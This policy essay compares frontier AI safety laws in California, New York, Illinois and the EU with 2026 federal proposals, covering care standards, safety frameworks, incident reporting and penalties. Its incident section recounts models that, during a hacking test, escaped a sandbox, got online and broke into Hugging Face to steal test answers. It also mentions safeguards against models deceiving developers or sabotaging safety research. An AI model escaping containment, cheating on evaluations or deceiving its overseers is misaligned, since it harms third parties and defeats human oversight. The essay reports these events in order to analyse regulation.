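On 7 August, eight days before the amendments, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" for effective regulation in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. The version they were defending still required reasonable assurance.

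Acting early also has drawbacks. A later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a warning that precautions based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless, but that waiting for better evidence may make it impossible to reduce the risk at all. Which mistake is worse depends on whether the first serious accident is likely to be survivable and instructive. With ordinary products it usually is, and negligence law has made them safer through successive lawsuits, but legislators can't assume the same when a law is aimed at mass-casualty weapons.

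The "too late" reply is stronger against Anthropic's July proposal than against the bill that passed. In the August version, only the main penalty required harm or an imminent threat. Even before anyone was hurt, the ban on risky releases and the requirements for published protocols and yearly audits would have applied, and a court could have issued an injunction.

### Whether the standard is too vague

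Some critics disliked the new wording as much as the old. SC Magazine reported that Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, called the amendments "window dressing". Another critic asked about reasonable care, "Who evaluates this? A government board?"

A court would have made the final decision, in a lawsuit brought by the attorney general. The state board that the bill created would have overseen the computing thresholds, the rules for auditors and some non-binding guidance. But the worry behind the question is legitimate, and the bill's supporters shared it. As early as April, the Senate Judiciary Committee had noted that reasonableness is a common standard in tort law, but that the word appeared in so many of the bill's definitions and duties that people might struggle to interpret it. The August text did not fix this, since it required a developer to take *reasonable*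 care to avoid an *unreasonable* risk, by means that included *reasonable* cybersecurity.

Drivers, doctors and builders can work under a standard of "reasonable" care because courts have decided thousands of cases about them. AI developers would have had no such cases to consult. There would never have been many if the law worked as intended, since a lawsuit for the main penalty would arise only after something had gone badly wrong or very nearly had. The meaning of reasonable care would have had to come from published protocols, audit reports and the practices of rival companies.

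Legislators could have written a more precise rule by specifying which tests to run and which scores to pass. Anthropic opposed this, arguing that the list would soon be wrong. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition complained in the spring that nobody could tell what would qualify as an industry best practice. Legislators could not satisfy both. Because testing methods change every few months, a vague duty is probably the lesser problem, provided that the penalty for an honest misjudgement is small. But SB 1047's main penalty could reach tens of millions of dollars for an expensive model, which makes the complaint about vagueness harder to dismiss.

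### Whether anyone can prove a negative

Critics' argument that nobody could show a model lacks a dangerous ability, because this means proving a negative, is logically weak. Auditors give reasonable assurance of a negative every year when they report that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement. Versions of SB 1047 from June onwards also ruled out any demand for certainty, and even the February text required a developer only to exclude the possibility "reasonably".

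Strong assurance is difficult to get from testing. If testers make 3,000 attempts to get dangerous help from a model and all of them fail, they can be about 95 percent confident that attempts of that kind succeed less than once in 1,000 tries. But a popular model might face a million such attempts, and at a success rate just below that limit, nearly 1,000 would succeed. The calculation also assumes that real attackers use the same methods as the testers, but a determined attacker looks for methods the testers missed.

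Under the February bill's exemption, a developer avoided this problem if its model was weaker than one already known to be harmless. But a developer building the world's most capable model has no stronger model to compare it with.

So the objection had some force against "reasonably exclude the possibility" and "reasonable assurance", at least for the leading companies. It is much weaker against reasonable care, which requires a developer to show what it did and why. A developer can prove that it ran a test, hired competent people and acted on the results. The drawback is that a company can meet this standard without anyone knowing whether its model is safe.

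### Whether tort law already requires it

A law requiring AI developers to be careful might seem redundant if California's Civil Code already made people liable for carelessness. The bill's author made part of this argument when he reminded critics that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer. Anthropic described the bill as mostly a way of "strengthening and clarifying existing tort law".

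The clarification would have mattered most when a criminal misused a model. Courts are often reluctant to blame a supplier for a customer's deliberate crime. Anthropic wrote that nobody would hold a laptop's maker responsible for an attack a terrorist planned on it, because the maker has no realistic way to prevent the attack. But a developer can in principle train a model to refuse, and Anthropic concluded that developers therefore "owe a duty to investigate potentially catastrophic downstream uses". A judge might agree without a new statute, but developers and victims cannot be sure of that in advance.

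SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general sue over an imminent threat, whereas an ordinary negligence claim requires a victim who has already been injured. Victims usually struggle to find out what happened inside a company, and the bill would have required developers to keep test records and unredacted protocols for as long as a model was publicly available, plus five years. It would also have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability onto its customers. The bill stated that its duties were cumulative with all others, so existing law would still have applied.

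The redundancy argument therefore fails for the bill as a whole, because the audits, paperwork and release ban added new burdens. But some opponents were inconsistent about the duty of care itself. If developers already owed reasonable care to anyone their models might hurt, a statute requiring the same care could hardly be ruinous. After Newsom's veto, it was still up to the courts to decide how far a developer's duty to the victims of a customer's crime extended.

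### New York's deleted ban

Under New York's original RAISE Act, a large developer had to hold back any frontier model whose deployment carried an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. This rule did not mention care or assurance, so compliance depended only on how risky the deployment was. A developer could have broken it despite testing diligently, if the tests missed a danger. Skipping the tests would have broken other parts of the act, but not this rule unless the deployment created an unreasonable risk.

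The act did not define "unreasonable". Tort lawyers usually weigh a risk against the cost of avoiding it, as in the Hand formula. If the only way to avoid the risk is to withhold the model, the cost includes the model's lost benefits. If those benefits are worth $5 billion a year and the possible loss is $10 billion, as before, withholding the model for a year would be worthwhile only if the chance of disaster that year was above 50 percent. On this reading, a 1-in-100 chance of 1,000 deaths would not be an unreasonable risk, and the ban would almost never apply.

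A court could instead have limited the risk regardless of the benefits, as nuclear regulators do when they set targets for the yearly chance of a reactor accident. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, deploying the same model would have been illegal. One reading allows 500 times as much risk as the other, and "unreasonable" could mean either. SB 1047's release ban had the same ambiguity.

New York courts will not have to choose, because the amendments that Governor Hochul signed in March 2026 deleted the prohibition and brought the act into line with California's SB 53. A large developer that publishes a framework, follows it and reports honestly does not violate either law by releasing a model that a jury might think too dangerous. Neither state's frontier law now contains a general standard of care for releasing a model, though people injured by the model could still sue for negligence, and a federal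 duty of care came up in the Senate in 2026.

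## Laws that make developers publish and follow a safety framework

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to keep safety promises that the developers write themselves, instead of holding them to a standard of care. Suppose a company tests how well its models could help someone make a biological weapon. It decides that the danger begins at a score of 70 out of 100 and publishes a promise to add extra safeguards to any model that scores higher. The company breaks the law if it releases a model that scores 75 without those safeguards. But because the state doesn't set the threshold, the company doesn't break the law by releasing a model that scores 60 without them, even if the danger really begins at 50.

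The state laws made a voluntary practice mandatory. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 leading AI companies committed to writing and publishing safety frameworks. CSIS ranks those commitments among the least demanding of the nine schemes it compared. A year later, California's legislators found that the major developers already published frameworks as a matter of good practice, but their reporting was too uneven to protect the public.

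### Why California turned to disclosure

In his 2024 message vetoing SB 1047, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later quoted, Governor Newsom agreed that developers should adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe consequences. But he rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He wanted better evidence about where the technology was heading before the state decided how safe it had to be.

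Newsom asked a group of experts to supply that evidence. The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The group summed up its approach as "trust but verify". It argued that the state should let developers choose their own methods, because they know far more about their models than any state agency does. In return, developers should disclose what they do, and outsiders should be able to check it. The group favoured incident reporting, whistleblower protections and third-party evaluations, in which independent experts test a model.

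SB 53 was a short bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster until July, when Wiener rewrote it around the experts' advice, as his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The new version required independent audits of large developers. That requirement was still in the August text, which *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), published by Stanford Law School, lists section by section. By September the bill no longer required audits, and developers only had to disclose to what extent they had involved outside evaluators. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. New York's legislators also dropped an audit requirement from the RAISE Act, after what CSIS describes as fierce opposition.

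The final law therefore kept the experts' trust in developers but dropped the strongest form of verification. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the September bill "very light-touch". Newsom thought it "does a little, not enough", according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Legislators wrote in the bill's findings that safety would partly depend on developers "taking due care", but they did not make due care a duty, so the attorney general cannot sue over a lack of care alone.

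### What a developer must publish

As enacted, California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it "approaches" ten topics. These include its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses a threshold, its security for unreleased model weights, and its response to incidents.

The word "approaches" lets developers choose how much to commit to. For example, one of the ten topics is the use of outside assessors. A framework covers that topic if it promises to hire a named laboratory before every release, but also if it only promises to consider outside help where appropriate, which obliges the developer to do almost nothing.

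A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Developers must also publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must summarise its risk assessments and describe the role of any outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. Most companies already publish a "system card" with each major model, and the law lets them put the required information there. Developers can publish the report when they release the model, so outsiders get no chance to object beforehand.

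Developers may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years, which would help the attorney general in a later investigation.

### What a developer must report to the state

The public reports cover released models, but often only a company's staff can use its most capable model. Large developers must therefore send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule.

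The duty applies only if the developer has made an assessment. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that such a rule rewards a company for assessing less, unless the law also sets minimum requirements for assessments. SB 53 only partly remedies this, by requiring the framework to explain how the developer assesses internal risks.

The internal-use summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. The law expressly lets officials share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports with the governor, the legislature and the federal government. That provision does not mention the summaries, so an alarming one might not be shared beyond the emergency office.

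A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The report to the emergency office need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. Members of the public can also submit reports.

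### False statements and whistleblowers

The two remaining duties are meant to keep developers truthful in the documents they publish. No frontier developer may make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a large one also may not misrepresent its compliance with its framework. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith does not cover violations of the framework itself, so a company could owe a penalty for a violation even if it sincerely thought it had complied.

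Outsiders will rarely know whether a company ran the tests it described, so detecting violations depends largely on its staff. SB 53 bars a developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee who sues over a dismissal, for example, must first show that the report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report a monthly update.

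SB 53's whistleblower protection is strong, but few people qualify for it. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and sees a colleague delete a bad test result probably does not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a breach of SB 53, but might not cover a warning about a danger that breaks no law. The July draft also protected contractors, who do much of the outside testing. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed who is covered.

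### New York's office and Illinois's auditors

New York's amended RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office can make rules and must publish a yearly report. It will probably matter more than the shorter deadline, which brings in the same few reports sooner because New York copied California's definition of an incident. The office could ask for more detail, and the department is used to examining companies that are reluctant to share information.

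Illinois restored the audit requirement, so large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, this is the main difference between Illinois's law and the others, which are otherwise nearly identical.

Unlike a financial auditor, who applies accounting rules written by others, an auditor under the Illinois law will compare a developer's conduct with the developer's own framework. This can work well when the framework is specific. For example, if a developer promised that outside biologists would test every model for at least two weeks before release, the auditor can check the contracts, dates and results and find that the biologists had only four days to test one model.

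If the developer promised "appropriate" testing, the auditor has no standard for judging whether four days of testing was enough. An auditor also can't certify that a threshold of 70 is safe just by confirming that the developer applied it. A clean audit would show that the developer kept its promises, but readers could easily mistake it for a finding that the model is safe.

The audit is still useful because an auditor can see records that a journalist can't. ARI complained that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two newer laws that move the state partway towards audits without making them compulsory. SB 813 lets the state accredit independent verification organisations, and a court may consider their assessment if someone later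 sues the developer. AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence from 2029.

### The European code of practice

The European Union also lets developers write their own frameworks, but asks them to justify the contents. Its July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act's binding duties. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models and requires every signatory to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

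For each risk, the developer defines tiers and decides which are acceptable. It must justify those criteria, leave a safety margin, and go ahead only if it can show that the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. The company with the threshold of 70 would have to explain to the EU's AI Office why it had not chosen 50. In California, it could publish the number with a short account of its method, and no official would have to approve or discuss it.

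The code also calls for outside evaluators to test a model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. Its deadlines for reporting serious incidents run from two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The AI Office gained the power to fine developers in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million.

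"Acceptable" is no more precise than "unreasonable" was in SB 1047, and the developer still makes the first judgement. The code adds a regulator that can question that judgement and impose a serious fine. Developers may use the same document to comply in both Europe and California. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, uses the code's term "systemic risk" and its four categories, and OpenAI also relies on it to comply with SB 53. A promise that OpenAI made to comply with the European code may therefore bind it in California. Manipulation is probably the exception, because SB 53 defines a framework as a plan for managing catastrophic risks and does not list manipulation among them.

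### A vague promise

SB 53 had its first test in February 2026, five weeks after it took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework at the time called for special safeguards at that level, to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, found no sign of these safeguards and alleged that OpenAI had broken the law.

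OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it had explained this in the report that accompanied the model. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on indirect tests. Nathan Calvin, by then at the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

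A court would have to decide whether to read unclear wording in OpenAI's framework in favour of the state or the company. Judges usually read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the state. But they are reluctant to punish anyone for breaking an unclear rule, which would favour OpenAI. Courts must interpret SB 53 liberally, in line with its purposes, which helps the state a little. Reading the framework in OpenAI's favour would also have the odd result that a company could escape its duty to follow its own rules by writing them badly.

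A worse problem is that the law discourages developers from making precise promises, because they can be penalized for breaking them. A company that commits to 14 days of outside testing risks a penalty if it stops after 13, while a rival that promises "appropriate" testing does not. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 only requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice, which it may change, and not to violate the plan or lie about it.

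### Missing results

The second allegation concerned a clearer promise in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* to assign each new model a tier from one to three for each of the framework's four risks. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project found no tiers in the published documents for three releases between June and September: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra.

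OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It said it had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. The newer framework, it said, explained how those practices fitted regulatory requirements. This answers part of the complaint, since the older framework covers cyber risk and OpenAI published a "critical" rating for Astra. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment of loss of control.

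OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. In that case, it followed that part of its framework but might have breached the separate duty to summarise its assessments and results. If it never assigned them, it broke the framework. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, but an auditor could quickly find out.

### Changing the promise before a release

A developer can also avoid breaking a promise in its framework by changing the framework first. Suppose the company in the first example raises its threshold from 70 to 80 on a Monday and releases the model that scored 75 on Tuesday. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the new framework. The state could argue that a company must follow the published version until it publishes another, but the text does not settle this. Even if the state is right, the company could publish the new framework and release the model on the same morning.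 It has to give a justification for the change, but the law sets no standard for whether that justification is adequate.

Before SB 53, companies had already changed their rules shortly before a launch. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to the model so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic recorded the change in its public list of revisions, and SB 53 would have required little more.

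*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay from the Midas Project, quotes a 2024 warning by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that voluntary frameworks "will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that training a frontier model costs so much that companies depend on investors and suppliers of computing power, who will not tolerate commitments that reduce their returns. A legal duty changes this incentive only if breaking or weakening a commitment is worse for the company than keeping it, and SB 53 requires only a short explanation from a company that weakens one.

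### An incident that nobody had to report

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model could attack software. According to Arnold and Llerena, the company's researchers switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible.

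This looks like the kind of event for which legislators created incident reports. Yet three of the four categories in the state laws require actual harm, such as an injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. It has further conditions, which Arnold and Llerena apply in turn:

- The models must have used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI. They cheated on its test, but it is unclear whether they tried to hide what they were doing.
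- The deception must not have occurred in a test designed to produce it. This was a test of hacking, but nobody had designed it to provoke an attack on a real company.
- The incident must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". This is the hardest condition to meet, because the damage was small and a long way from 50 casualties or $1 billion.

Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, stated more definitely in *An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into another company* that the incident would not have triggered a report in any of the three states. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's officials took the same view.

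The third condition defeats the purpose of the report. A state usually needs the details of an incident to judge whether it points to a greater risk of catastrophe, but the developer has to report an incident only after concluding that it does. If OpenAI had filed a report, its short and plain statement would not have had to cover how secure the sandbox was, what instructions the models had, or how long the company took to notice. Arnold and Llerena want reports to cover unexpected events that reveal advanced capabilities or security failures, even if no one is hurt. They also want agencies to have the power to investigate and to revise the rules as they learn.

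Pho reports that Wiener regretted the narrower law. SB 1047 might not have settled the matter, though, because it counted a model's unrequested autonomous behaviour as an incident only if the behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the attack.

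### Penalties and the lawsuit against OpenAI

Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53. The maximum is $1 million, which is less than a company just above the law's revenue threshold takes in each day. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that publishes nothing breaks the law but owes no penalty under it. Covered employees can sue over retaliation, but no other private party can sue under the act. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the figures in the original RAISE Act.

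The maximum penalty depends on how courts count violations. If each of the three OpenAI releases without published tiers counted as one violation, the company could owe at most $3 million. If each missing tier counted separately, three releases with four risks each would make 12 violations, and the maximum would be $12 million. Neither sum would trouble a leading developer much, but a public finding that it had broken its safety promises might, especially if its customers include banks and governments.

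Attorney General Rob Bonta began a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on 15 November, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (*It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The claims include deceptive statements about safety and public nuisance, a very old claim against conduct that harms the community at large (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

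A nuisance claim does not depend on SB 53's definitions, so the state does not have to show that 50 people were at risk. SB 53 leaves such claims available because its duties add to those under other laws. The suit suggests that existing law may cover conduct that SB 53's reporting rules missed. SB 53 may still help in such cases, because a developer's published promises are good evidence of what it knew and what it told the public.

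### The defenders' reply

Supporters of disclosure laws can point out that the public learned of both alleged breaches because OpenAI had published its framework. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety policy broke no AI law, and a watchdog could only complain. John Bailey of AEI argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly argues that disclosure provides information that later policy will need.

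The reply is persuasive about detailed rules, because any particular test a legislature chose in 2024 would probably be outdated by now. It is less persuasive about verification, because an auditor or inspector can check whether a company did what it promised without a fixed list of tests. *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026), also from Stanford Law School, makes this distinction when it describes the law as providing only "disclosure of intent".

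The fullest assessment of SB 53 so far is the Carnegie Endowment's November study, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026). Its writers include Cuéllar, who helped lead the governor's working group and has since joined Anthropic, so it is a sympathetic review. Ziosi and colleagues defend the law as a way to avoid regulating too early or too late, but they found that the risks had become more concrete within a year, with models exploiting unknown flaws and gaining access to outside databases. They conclude that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also think early decisions about how much detail to expect in a framework will shape the system for years.

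It is too soon to judge the law by the number of reports. The emergency office's first anonymized yearly summary of incidents and the attorney general's first summary of whistleblowers' reports are due from January 2027. Very few incident reports from developers could mean that little went wrong or that the definition excluded most of what did.

On 18 November, California's government published recommendations that would replace much of the disclosure model (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment, and developers would have to report more kinds of incident. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The proposals also include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in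 which AI systems design their own successors without human input. The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts, and Newsom leaves office in January.

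## Federal proposals to set standards and block dangerous models

Under the state laws, a developer decides for itself whether its model is safe enough to release. The federal proposals of 2026 would give a private assessor, the commerce secretary or a court a say in that decision.

| Proposal | What the developer must show | Who judges | If it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | That a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk ("very large" developers only) | A licensed private organisation | A critical report, and an emergency order if catastrophic risk is imminent |
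| Senate draft, September (as reported) | That it has met a duty of care | The commerce secretary | The government can block the release, and the developer can go to court |
| Anthropic's draft, October (as reported) | Nothing in advance, but evaluators look for imminent risks | Registered private evaluators, then a court | A court can block the model |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, December | No binding federal standard | Private verifiers | The government can block a dangerous model |
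| MONITOR Act, December | Enough to win approval | A new regulator, relying on private verifiers | No release |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December | That the model meets government safety standards | Government testers inside the company | The commerce secretary can block the release |

### Private verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The July House text would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Within 180 days, this official would have to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and write the rules for licensing independent verification organisations.

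The Act would require two kinds of outside check, according to Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation. Every large developer would need a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own framework, much as in Illinois. A very large developer would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. For example, if a company promised extra safeguards for any model scoring above 70 on a weapons test, the auditor would check that it had kept the promise, while the verifier could conclude that the threshold should have been 50.

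At least every six months, the verifier would report to the company and the Under Secretary simultaneously. The company would have 14 days to describe its planned corrections, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether they were adequate. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have to report that within seven days. The company would also have to publish each report, with redactions.

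Verifiers would see unredacted records and systems. NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that similar audits in the June draft could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July text lets a company impose only narrowly tailored confidentiality rules and requires the verifier to disclose any material limit on its access.

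Supporters want verifiers to compete. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argued that nobody can write perfect rules for such a fast-moving technology. He preferred a market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". The Act makes them accountable mainly to the regulator. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If only two or three verifiers existed, the Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke a licence.

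ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should do the checking at first, because no private market for it exists yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), responding to OpenAI's federal blueprint, similarly thought that government testers might be faster and more independent, given that there are only about five frontier laboratories to assess. The FRONTIER Act's timetable supports this argument. The duty to hire a verifier begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity for the work. If the licensing rules took the full 180 days, no developer would have to hire a verifier for about 18 months, and probably longer.

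### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

The verifier would judge whether a company had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The Act defines these as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Unlike a fixed ceiling on the chance of disaster, this test allows more risk for more useful models.

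Suppose a disaster would kill 10,000 people, a loss of $100 billion at $10 million a life. The table shows the results of both tests for three cases over one year, with the ceiling set at a 1-in-1,000 chance.

| Case | Benefits | Chance of disaster | Expected loss | Do benefits outweigh risk? | Under the ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A popular general assistant | $20 billion | 1 in 100 | $1 billion | Yes | No |
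| The same assistant with $200 million of extra safeguards | $19.8 billion | 1 in 2,000 | $50 million | Yes | Yes |
| A little-used research model | $40 million | 1 in 2,000 | $50 million | No | Yes |

The assistant without extra safeguards passes the FRONTIER test and would keep passing until its chance of causing a disaster reached 1 in 5. The research model is 20 times less likely to cause a disaster, but it fails because so few people benefit from it.

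The extra safeguards cost $200 million and reduce the expected loss by $950 million, so a court using the Hand formula would call the developer negligent for leaving them out. The FRONTIER test wouldn't require them, because it compares a model's total benefits with its total catastrophic risk, and the benefits already outweigh the risk. A developer can therefore pass the test without taking every precaution that is worth its cost.

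A fixed ceiling can also lead to a bad decision. It would forbid a medical model that would save 5,000 lives a year but had a 1-in-100 chance of killing 10,000 people, even though the model would, on average, save 50 times as many people as it killed. A ceiling is easier to defend when the benefits are mostly commercial and the people at risk don't share in them.

A verifier could be stricter than this arithmetic by giving extra weight to the largest disasters, because the Act does not require anyone to put benefits and deaths into dollars or to multiply probabilities by losses. The regulations could encourage this by setting minimum requirements for assessments.

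The result also depends on which benefits count. If last year's model already provides $19.5 billion of the assistant's $20 billion in benefits, the new model adds only $500 million, less than its expected loss of $1 billion. The Act refers to the benefits "of a frontier model" without saying whether to subtract what people could get from an older one. A company selling the model would prefer to count the full $20 billion. The Act also weighs all anticipated benefits against catastrophic risks alone, so fraud, or an accident that kills 40 people, would not count against the model.

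Uncertainty about the chance of disaster might matter little. If one expert put the assistant's risk at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10, the expected loss would range from $100 million to $10 billion, still well below the benefits. Under a fixed ceiling on risk, the decision would depend on which estimate was used.

### What happens after a bad assessment

The Act requires a very large developer to hire a verifier, give it access, respond to its recommendations and publish its reports, but does not directly require the developer to reach acceptable levels. A developer that neglected these steps could owe $1 million a day for each violation, or $30 million after 30 days. The penalty clause would not clearly apply to a developer that cooperated fully and still received a bad assessment.

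The developer must describe how it has implemented, or intends to implement, the recommended corrections, but no clause clearly requires it to make them. The government might argue that the duty is implied, since the Act refers to "corrective action obligations" and requires the Under Secretary to make rules on when corrective action is mandatory. The drafters could resolve this ambiguity by adding one sentence.

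Even without that sentence, a bad assessment would have consequences. Customers and investors could read the published version, and state attorneys general could sign up to receive the reports. If the verifier found that a model's inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

The Act would also require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. A loss of control counts as such an incident even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face.

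### Emergency orders

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". If the secretary served a provisional order on 1 March and the developer requested a hearing on 11 March, the last permitted day, the secretary would have until 10 April to decide the case. The provisional order would expire on 15 April, leaving at least five days to replace it with a final order lasting up to 90 days. Each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that time.

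The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. At the hearing, the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order, although a hearing officer chosen by the secretary may preside.

The developer cannot go to court until the secretary issues a final order, except to bring constitutional claims. If the secretary let the provisional order expire instead, the developer could lose 45 days of business without a judge reviewing the evidence. The secretary could not repeat the order on the same facts, which limits the harm. A federal court in Washington can set aside a final order if it is unlawful or "arbitrary" and "capricious", a test that gives officials considerable leeway.

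The word "imminent" may limit the secretary less than it seems to, because the Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk can be present today even if the catastrophe itself is unlikely and years away, so on a literal reading, almost any catastrophic risk from an existing model would qualify. A court might well reject that reading because it would make the word "imminent" pointless, but the drafters could have avoided the question by requiring the harm itself to be imminent.

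Breaking an emergency order could cost a developer $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison. Unless it stated otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the model, including slightly retrained and renamed ones, and later models trained largely on its outputs.

### How the White House restrains models now

The executive branch already restricts models without a statute written for that purpose. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call reported. The Commerce Department also used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities, according to a July press release from Rep. Lieu's office, *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* describes the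 administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

Leading companies have also voluntarily agreed to give the government more information about their work. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups acknowledged these agreements but warned that they reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

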